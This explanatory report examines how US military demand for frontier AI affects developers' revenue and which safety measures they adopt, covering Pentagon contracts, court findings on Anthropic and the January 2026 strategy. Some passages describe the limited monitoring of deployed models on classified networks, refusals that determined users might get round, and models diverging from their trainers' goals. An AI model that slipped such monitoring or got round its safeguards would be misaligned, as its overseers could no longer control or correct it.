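# Military demand for frontier AI and its effect on which safety measures are adopted

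## What makes frontier AI a dual-use technology, and what counts as a safety measure?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, train them and sell access to consumers, businesses and governments. Since 2024 the customers have included US defence and intelligence agencies. Harris and Cho's briefing for the US Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among these agencies' reported uses of Anthropic's Claude models. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) is an unusual buyer because it can write its own terms into contracts, can exclude a supplier on security grounds, and has its own concerns about who else might obtain the technology.

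A military customer could speed up the development of frontier AI, and it could also change which safety measures developers adopt. One effect can occur without the other. An armed force could pay a small share of the industry's costs and still decide what its suppliers may forbid, or pay most of those costs and leave the safeguards alone. Here, "safety measure" means any step that lowers the chance of harm from a model, such as a contract clause or a lock on a server room.

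### One model for invoices and intelligence reports

A dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's rules, includes software in the definition as well as physical goods. Guichet.lu's *Definition of dual-use items*, from the Luxembourg government's portal, gives as examples a computer of a certain capacity, a mechanical component that could go into a missile, and a naturally occurring virus strain such as Ebola. An item qualifies because of what it can do, regardless of what its maker intended. Read literally, this definition covers many ordinary items, such as lorries, so export authorities work from lists of specified items and technical thresholds.

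A gas centrifuge suits that approach well. It only separates uranium isotopes, and its civilian and military uses differ in enrichment level, which inspectors can measure. Most power reactors run on uranium with roughly 3 to 5 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, while a weapon usually takes around 90 percent. The machines are also bulky, and inspectors who get into the hall can count them.

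Very little of this applies to a language model. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and the same weights can summarise a supplier's invoices or a stack of intelligence reports, depending on the text the user puts in. Someone has to see the prompts to know which job the model is doing, and the developer may be unable to see them on a classified network. A model is also easier to copy than a centrifuge plant, because anyone who copies the weights has the model, whereas someone who steals centrifuge drawings still has to build the plant.

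Military customers sometimes get their own versions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), described Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models built for national security users, which have different safeguards from the civilian models and can analyse documents marked "Top Secret". The model weights on a classified network are therefore not always the ones a bank uses. But the underlying skill is the same, so there is no measurable threshold between civilian and military models like the one between reactor fuel and weapons material.

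The Pentagon has also bought frontier AI for general-purpose use. On July 14, 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a chain of tasks with little step-by-step direction. Doug Matty, then head of the office, spoke of using commercially available AI for warfighting, intelligence and business systems. OpenAI had received its award before the others. DefenseScoop described it as a prototype "other transaction" agreement, a type of contract exempt from many of the usual procurement rules, with work due to finish in July 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Three companies to develop artificial intelligence (AI) for military command and control* described the other three awards similarly, as prototypes for both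 warfighting and office computing. According to Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support, though it had earlier named intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection as areas of interest. The $200 million ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay under each award and does not show how much any developer received.

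### Five kinds of safety measure

Safety measures for these models come in five main kinds: use limits, model behaviour, testing, security, and limits on development or release. For a military buyer, the important difference is whom each measure restrains, which may be the customer, the developer, or outsiders such as thieves and terrorists.

A use limit is a contractual or policy term that forbids certain uses of a model. The most frequently cited example is Anthropic's usage policy for its Pentagon work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that this policy was looser than the commercial one, and that by January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. A use limit binds only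 the customer, so it does not restrain someone who steals the model's weights.

Model behaviour is what training and filters lead a model to do or decline, regardless of who is asking. Refusals are its most visible form. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the general commercial model. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to enable uses suited to the agency's mission and expertise. The court did not describe the prompts, but in general a refusal meant to stop a terrorist also restricts legitimate customers, because the model has little information to distinguish an epidemiologist from a dangerous person asking the same question.

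Besides training models to refuse some requests, developers train them to do reliably what the user intends. Language models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and the court noted that this risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. Training against that failure restrains the model without taking anything away from the customer, and a military commander has at least as much reason to want it as a bank does. An official or developer who talks about "removing safeguards" could mean either kind of training.

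Testing shows what a model can do and how it fails. Harris and Cho cite a December 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models. The report found that safeguards were improving but that every system tested had vulnerabilities. A test result restrains a developer only if someone can delay a release or a sale because of it, and that power varies a good deal. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up only a voluntary framework for the US government and industry to evaluate frontier models together.

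A buyer is in a stronger position if it insists on tests and refuses to deploy a model until it passes them. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, doubted that the Pentagon would insist. In AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency unforeseen risks as DoD forges ahead*, she said that some experimental and research contracts may not require test and evaluation, and argued that the Pentagon's frontier AI projects needed independent assessment because they address critical national security problems. Her objection does not establish that the Pentagon skipped the tests.

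Security measures protect a model's weights and the systems they run on, mostly from outsiders such as spies, thieves and criminal hackers. In June 2025, for instance, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, authorised Claude under FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies cloud services, at the highest security levels for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. The authorisation concerns the protection of government data in the cloud, and is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights against theft. Weight theft may well be the more serious problem, since a thief can run a stolen model without the developer's monitoring or any contractual limits. The developer bears much of the cost of good security, and the customer can still use the model in all the ways it wanted.

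Some safety measures limit a model's development or release. A developer may pause training, delay a launch or offer a model only to chosen users. Some developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie such steps to dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic released a model called Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because, it said, the model was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. A restricted release means the developer forgoes sales and outsiders cannot use the model, but it restrains a security agency only if the agency is also denied access. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior US officials before it made Mythos available outside the company, and later extended access to government partners. A restricted release can therefore leave a government agency with better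 AI than its rivals.

Governments can also impose such limits. On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to keep two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, and restored them after the department lifted the controls on June 30. Harris and Cho correctly treat the episode as an export control, but it also had the effect of temporarily halting the models' release.

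### How a model reaches a classified network

Governments keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so analysts working on one cannot use a model through its developer's website, and someone has to make the model available on the network itself. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership between Anthropic and Palantir Technologies, a data software contractor. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, also through partners' platforms. Anthropic needed its own clearance to support classified projects. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, the Pentagon body that vets contractors, granted it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review.

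In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the later steps in a case Anthropic brought after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in a dispute over two of the company's use limits. Anthropic delivers the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then run security tests and their own evaluations, comparing the model's answers to realistic prompts with a baseline and with human responses. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not supervise. Once they approve and deploy the model, it does not change. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and it cannot patch the model as a software company would patch a program. Each new version is a newly trained model and goes through the tests again.

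The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and they fare quite differently on the way to a classified network:

- **Training** travels with the model, because its effects are in the weights.
- **Monitoring** mostly stays behind. The commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt anything.
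- **Usage policy** survives on paper. The court called it "a purely contractual limit": Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of how the Pentagon uses the model.

If the Pentagon had broken the policy, then, Anthropic could have objected or gone to court, provided it found out.

Much of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who is not a neutral witness. But the government had strong reason to contradict him and did not. Its lawyers wrote that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's true concern, and shifted their argument to the possibility that Anthropic might supply a tampered update. The account therefore seems reliable on the question of access, but it covers only one developer. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies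 on classified systems, and those companies' arrangements may differ.

A second court has since given more weight to restrictions built into a model through training. In September 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a separate designation, which rested on a broader statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that this counted as "manipulating" the product even without any bad motive.

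Although the two courts disagreed on much, their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot intervene in a deployed model to enforce its usage policy, but if it has trained the model to decline a task, the model will tend to decline it on a classified network too. A customer who objects to a use limit in the contract can negotiate its removal without changing the model, whereas permanently removing a trained refusal requires training a replacement. The AI Security Institute's results suggest, however, that a determined user might get round the refusal in the meantime.

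## How much of frontier AI investment comes from military demand?

Military customers pay directly for very little of frontier AI. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to OpenAI and Anthropic could have added at most a percent or two to each company's revenue, and private investors and the big cloud companies put up nearly all the money for training and data centres. Governments also help the industry without buying anything, for instance by leasing it land or speeding up its permits, and they often cite national security. That help may matter more than the contracts, but it is much harder to measure.

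### Contracts and revenue

Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or an average of at most $100 million a year. The company's run rate (its current revenue scaled up to a full year) was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026). Harris and Cho put it at $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May. The contract's maximum average annual value was therefore about 0.7 percent of the run rate in February and 0.2 percent in May, a fall due entirely to commercial growth.

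OpenAI's award was larger relative to its sales. Its revenue run rate was $10 billion in June 2025, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract*, and the full $200 million, for about a year's work, would have been roughly 2 percent of annual revenue at that rate. xAI sold far less than either company in 2025, so the same ceiling could have mattered much more to it.

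When OpenAI signed, the Pentagon legally committed to pay just under $2 million, less than 1 percent of the contract's headline value (Breaking Defense, 2025). However, the article distinguished the award from other big Pentagon technology contracts because of its one-year schedule. Those contracts can spread their headline value over as much as a decade and guarantee only a small part of it.

It is hard to find out how much the Pentagon eventually paid. Poulson, an independent journalist, points out that agencies need not list "other transaction" agreements like OpenAI's on USAspending.gov, the government's public spending database. Harris and Cho found only one Anthropic contract there, a State Department award worth $18,960. Poulson identified a $3.5 million OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations. The Intercept had to sue for the records behind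 Biddle (2026), *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The small number of contracts listed in the database is therefore poor evidence that spending is low. The Pentagon's 2026 agreements for classified systems could be worth more than the 2025 awards without the public knowing.

Anthropic's share prospectus gives a better upper limit, at least for that company. Anthropic told prospective investors that government agency contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. That covers civilian as well as military agencies, and it should include classified work, because a company has to count revenue even from customers it may not name. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence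 on Big Tech partners* (2026), so 1 percent would be about $46 million. But the prospectus figure may leave out agencies that use Claude through Palantir or a cloud company, and Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales that year.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave a higher figure in court in March 2026, saying that hundreds of millions of dollars of that year's expected revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Rao was supporting a lawsuit in which a large loss helped his side. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, $500 million would be about 1.5 percent of a full year's revenue.

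Broader counts of military AI spending are also modest. Fortune (2024) found that the Pentagon had awarded roughly $670 million in AI contracts to nearly 323 companies in the two years after ChatGPT's release. That total covers all kinds of AI and averages about $2 million per company. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle is bigger, with a ceiling of $9 billion from late 2022 to 2028, but it also pays for ordinary storage and computing.

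AI developers spend investors' money as well as revenue. Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The ceiling on its Pentagon contract is about 0.14 percent of that. Amazon and Google, two of its investors, also supply much of its computing power. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing, chips and data centres over the coming decade. No known military contract is nearly large enough to support commitments of that size.

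SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is a partial exception. It told investors that strong relationships with US government agencies were critical to its business. Those relationships have more to do with rockets and satellites than with xAI's Grok models, but the government may have more influence over SpaceX than Grok's sales suggest.

### The $46 billion request

The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, includes a far larger sum: $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) describes a $29.5 billion plan called AI Arsenal, which would build highly secure data centres and buy supercomputers and graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. AI Arsenal is probably part of the $46 billion, since officials described both as government-owned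 AI infrastructure, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year. The Pentagon's request equals roughly 6 percent of that. The comparison is rough because the companies' total includes things like Amazon's warehouses and leaves out every other firm that builds data centres. More importantly, the four companies were already spending, while the Pentagon had only asked Congress for the money.

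Congress has been unenthusiastic, mainly about the administration's plan to pass the $46 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. The money was part of a $350 billion package, but in July 2026 the House adopted a budget resolution that left room for only $60 billion of defence spending through reconciliation over ten years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The Senate Budget Committee chose the same figure. Reconciliation cannot go ahead until both chambers adopt the same resolution, and by mid-November the full Senate had not adopted one.

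Senate appropriators then moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular annual budget, mostly for weapons. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence programme and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion, so the committee cannot have moved the full AI request. MeriTalk does not include AI infrastructure among the priorities it names.

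The Senate Appropriations Committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that one-time money gives suppliers a poor signal about future demand, though its complaint was not about AI. It also noted that temporary funding laws do not extend programmes funded through reconciliation. The Pentagon was operating under one of those laws until December 11, 2026, and generally could not start new programmes.

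The request became less likely to succeed when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said in October that he would keep pushing for at least $350 billion whatever the result. But by early December Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, was saying that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to a headline carried alongside Defense Daily's *Amentum Wins $5.2 Billion ICBM Engineering Contract*. The Pentagon may still get some of the $46 billion another way, but it would be a mistake to count the request as investment in frontier AI.

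Money for software was also short. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, noted that the White House's $87.6 billion emergency request of June 2026 had no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Lackey acknowledges that his employer, Onebrief, sells military planning software and would gain from such a line. He reports that the Pentagon buys most of its command software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, so a commander who wants an AI subscription may have to give up flight hours. The war with Iran had drained those accounts.

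The Pentagon also asked for nearly $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225 million the year before, according to Scripps News' *Pentagon’s 2027 budget proposes big spending on munitions for Iran conflict*. Very little of this money would pay for training frontier models. The group works on drones and AI-enabled weapons, and most of the money would buy hardware, though some of these systems may run models descended from commercial research.

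### Land, power and chips

Governments can also raise investment by making it cheaper or quicker. The Pentagon proposed in its January 2026 AI strategy to use private capital to expand its access to computing, particularly through new data centres on military land, according to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI* (2026). This would help a company struggling to find a site. But the company would pay for the building, and the Pentagon would be offering land partly because it wanted computing it could not afford to build alone.

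In Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, President Trump directed agencies to speed up approvals for large data centres and to make federal land available for them, including military sites. A project can qualify by protecting national security, but it can also qualify if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million or if it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load. Many purely commercial data centres would meet both the spending and the load thresholds, so a developer can get this help without having any military customers.

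Officials have also used military language for electricity. In Executive Order 14299 of May 2025, which was mostly about nuclear reactors, Trump told the Energy Department to begin designating AI data centres at its sites as "critical defense facilities" where appropriate. Edwards reports that the Pentagon's 2027 proposal also includes a National Security Investment Fund for energy systems, manufacturing and communications networks. If power is the main constraint on new data centres, as many builders think, such support could be worth more to the industry than any chatbot contract. It is unclear how much of this support politicians would have provided anyway for the sake of jobs and growth.

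Chip policy offers firmer evidence. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion for chip manufacturing in the United States, the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $3 billion in 2024 for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. In August 2025 the government turned that award and some unpaid grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. A military requirement therefore directed public money to a particular manufacturer. But Intel makes few of the processors that developers use to train frontier models, so the case provides little evidence about whether anyone trained a larger model as a result.

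The US government has also used export controls to stop some chip sales on military grounds. In April 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, said it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion after the government required a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Officials justified the requirement by citing the chip's possible use in Chinese supercomputers.

The evidence that military arguments have changed investment in data centres is mostly rhetoric. Better evidence would be a company that built something it had previously rejected, or built it sooner, because of a defence lease or a security designation. Some companies may well have done so, but the commercial motive is strong enough to explain most of the boom by itself. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and its customers were asking for more computing than it had. Federal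 land and faster permits probably affect where and when companies build more than whether they build.

### When the military was the main customer

Unlike frontier AI, early computing in the United States was funded mainly by the government. Kenneth Flamm, an economist who wrote *Targeting the Computer* (1987) and *Creating the Computer* (1988), estimated that in 1950 the US government was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computer research and development, most of it through military agencies, while industry spent less than $5 million. Companies then put in more of their own money, but from 1949 to 1959 the government still supplied an average of 59 percent of the computer research funding at the leading manufacturers, including IBM, General Electric and RCA.

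Defence buyers made up an even larger share of the early market for integrated circuits, which put several electronic components on one piece of silicon. John Tilton collected the figures in *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971). His defence category includes the space programme, whose Apollo guidance computer was one of the largest early users. The last column multiplies his total by the defence share.

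| Year | US production | Average price | Defence share | Defence purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

The government bought integrated circuits at $50 each when hardly anyone else would, for missiles and spacecraft in which weight mattered more than price. Manufacturers learned to make them cheaply by filling those orders, and commercial buyers arrived as the price fell. Defence purchases grew nearly thirtyfold in six years, but their share of the market fell by almost two-thirds because commercial purchases grew faster.

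The Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, was the Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to do something similar for AI. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on it, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). The agency chose three military applications to spur the research: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. The programme helped advance parallel computers and chip design, but it did not produce the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for. Even tripled to allow for inflation, the initiative's $1 billion equals only what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend every day and a half in 2026.

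When the military is the first to fund a technology, it can specify the product. Missile designers told chip makers how reliable a circuit had to be, and DARPA told its contractors which problems to work on. Businesses and consumers, however, have already paid for a general frontier AI model by the time the Pentagon buys it, and the Pentagon pays for adaptation, secure hosting and tests. The Pentagon gets a far more capable product than it could have paid for alone, but its suppliers designed that product for other customers and could lose the Pentagon's business without going bankrupt.

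This comparison leaves out the decades of publicly funded research, including work that DARPA paid for, on which today's companies built. Frontier AI is therefore not a purely private achievement, but research grants from the 1980s do not give the Pentagon a say in what Anthropic or Google builds next.

### Future demand

Present revenue may understate how much military demand matters to investors, because they fund AI developers for what those companies might earn in ten years. A developer could reasonably charge the Pentagon low prices now in the hope of much larger orders later. The budget requests show how quickly those orders could grow. If Congress had approved the $46 billion and one developer had received all of it, the money would have roughly equaled Anthropic's revenue run rate in May 2026.

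The Pentagon wanted infrastructure that the government would own, so the money would have gone first to chip makers, builders and power suppliers rather than to one AI developer. Developers might then have sold models to run on that infrastructure, but the government would also have depended less on their data centres.

Anthropic's pitch to investors supports the same conclusion. The company suggested a potential market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the value of the work that knowledge workers worldwide did in 2025. The figure is not very reliable as a forecast, but it indicates whom Anthropic expects to sell to. The administration's entire defence request for 2027, including soldiers' pay and warships, was $1.5 trillion, or less than 4 percent of that market.

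Developers seem to value government customers for more than their current payments. Anthropic offered federal agencies access to Claude for $1 per user, and in October 2026 it replaced that offer with a 40 percent discount and no minimum spend, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic estimated that the new deal could save the government $1 billion. If that saving is just the discount, agencies would still pay about $1.5 billion, over a period the company did not specify. But the deal also covers state and local governments, and it came while the Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic, so it is better evidence of expected civilian demand than of military demand.

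The Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February 2026 is the closest thing to a direct test of how much investors count on military demand. If they had expected military sales to provide much of Anthropic's value, the loss of its largest military customer should have lowered its valuation. By late October, a month after an appeals court upheld the exclusion, people familiar with the company's share sale expected a valuation of between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion. The test is imperfect because Anthropic released stronger models during those months, the dispute brought it publicity, and investors may have expected a settlement. Still, that valuation is hard to reconcile with the view that military demand, present or future, pays for frontier AI.

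Rao's court filing suggests that the Pentagon could do far more damage to Anthropic by frightening its other customers than by cancelling its own orders. He estimated that Pentagon work worth hundreds of millions of dollars was at risk, but that the government's actions could cost Anthropic multiple billions in total in 2026. Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the US military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, and Rao argued that other customers might conclude they had to stop using Claude. Rao had an interest in a high estimate, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, but the comparison holds if he was even roughly right.

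## Which safeguards does the US military require, and which does it reject?

The Pentagon provides little of the funding for frontier AI, but it sets the terms of its own purchases. On paper, it still requires human judgment over the use of force, realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and AI systems that their operators can control. Since January 2026, it has rejected terms that let a supplier forbid lawful uses. It has also cut some of the staff and procedures that put its own rules into practice, and those cuts may matter more than the contract language.

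### Rules the Pentagon made for itself

In February 2020, Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles for military AI on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts. AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are the most concrete. A reliable system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses. A governable system can be disengaged or switched off when it behaves in unintended ways. These principles suit software that detects tanks in photographs better than they suit a chatbot, since nobody can list in advance everything soldiers will ask a chatbot to do.

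Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It permits such weapons on conditions, though it is sometimes mistaken for a ban. Their design must leave people with "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Because "appropriate" is vague, a commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, and against what kind of target, may meet the standard even if nobody approves each shot.

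The directive's procedures are more demanding. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some systems are exempt from the senior review, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent, though the legal review still applies. None of this covers a language model that suggests targets to an officer, because the officer makes the decision. The directive therefore does little to govern the military uses that currently suit frontier models best.

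People also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon, which is why Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the Pentagon's definitions. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The 2023 text applies until a new version replaces it.

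Military planners expect more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces choose what to attack, without announcing the change. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text says humans initiate actions in today's systems, and envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, which describes that autonomy only as a possible future. Directive 3000.09 would allow it if the weapons passed review.

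The framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 went further than the principles or the directive by listing forbidden uses. Some were already illegal, such as using AI to suppress free speech unlawfully, but others went beyond existing law. Agencies could not use AI to infer a person's emotional state, with narrow exceptions, or to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight. They could not circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequate warnings. They also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

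That list no longer applies, because Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded Biden's memorandum and its accompanying guidance. According to Edwards, the new memorandum bars the use of AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and calls for systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The fiscal 2025 defence act partly substitutes for the nuclear rule. Congress declared in the act that it is US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. A president cannot rescind the act by memorandum, but its declaration of policy is weaker than a ban.

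Outside readers disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes AI policy more cautious. The privacy advocacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses its promises on civil liberties as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with that month's executive order on AI security and reads the two as a turn towards caution. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The government had become more careful by June 2026 compared with Trump's first year back in office, Klare's baseline, when the administration placed fairly few restrictions on developers. Compared with October 2024, the rules for agencies had lost several specific prohibitions and gained mostly general aims.

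The status of the 2020 principles is less clear. No one seems to have openly withdrawn them, and they keep some force while the 2023 directive stands, because it requires autonomous weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. But in January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new strategy.

### The January 2026 strategy

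The Department of War (2026) published the strategy as a six-page memorandum from Hegseth dated January 9. The strategy also has a classified annex, so the public text may omit some safeguards and projects.

Its most disputed clause gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until July 8, to put Hegseth's standard "any lawful use" language into any Pentagon contract for AI services. The Pentagon soon asked for similar terms. OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept a request for "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform (Albergotti, 2026, *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*). Anthropic refused to drop two limits and lost its Pentagon business, while the May 2026 agreements with other companies referred to "lawful operational use" (The Decoder, *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting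 force"*).

The clause permits any lawful use, and a use that broke Directive 3000.09 might still be lawful because the directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute. If a supplier has agreed to any lawful use and nothing more, the Pentagon can later relax the directive without asking the supplier. A supplier that wants the current rules on autonomous weapons to last would have to write them into the contract, but the clause is meant to exclude that kind of term.

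Hegseth also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This goes a little further than the contract language, because it affects which models the Pentagon should choose. Read narrowly, it covers only written policies, not a model's trained refusals. In practice the distinction may not matter, since a model that refuses a lawful request obstructs the commander as much as a usage policy clause would, and arguably more.

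In the third clause, Hegseth told the AI office to arrange deliveries so that the Pentagon can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Fast updates could improve safety, because an old model can have known weaknesses that its successor lacks, and Hegseth described frontier models as becoming "smarter and more robust every day". But each new version has to repeat the tests for classified networks, and 30 days is not long to find out how a model fails. The criterion also favours the supplier that can get through those tests fastest, whose model may not be the most dependable.

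Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" to help meet such deadlines. It meets monthly under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief and can waive any requirement that does not come from statute. The barriers he listed include contracting and hiring rules, "test and evaluation and certification", and authorisations to operate, the security approvals that software needs before it can run on a military network. Some of these procedures surely are slow for no good reason. Others exist because an earlier system was fielded and did not work, and the public text contains no criteria for telling the two kinds apart. On a plain reading, the board could waive parts of Directive 3000.09, although the directive has its own waiver process and Hegseth did not mention the directive.

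The strategy's most quoted line is that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth probably meant alignment in the AI research sense, which is getting a model to pursue the goals that its developers and users intend. However, he did not define the word, and the sentence comes in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so he could conceivably have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. He gave no estimate of either risk. He ordered metrics on how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. A serious failure might show up in the mission metrics, but he did not ask anyone to count errors.

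The Pentagon wants some control over how models behave. In the same paragraph as the "any lawful use" clause, Hegseth ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity". The "unbiased AI" contract clauses of October 2026 are part of the same effort. The phrase comes from Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, in which Trump told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these principles into contracts and, if they cancel a contract because the supplier breached it, charge the supplier for removing the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

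A truthfulness requirement could make a model more dependable if the tests measure accuracy. Ideological neutrality is much harder to test, and an official who dislikes an accurate answer could call it biased. With both requirements, the government is asking developers to shape a model's answers through training, so its dispute with suppliers over safeguards is about who chooses the built-in restrictions, not whether models should have any.

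### What the Pentagon asked OpenAI for

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on the contract records it had sued for under the Freedom of Information Act. The records run to more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, according to Biddle. They cover the July 2025 agreements with all four developers and some later amendments.

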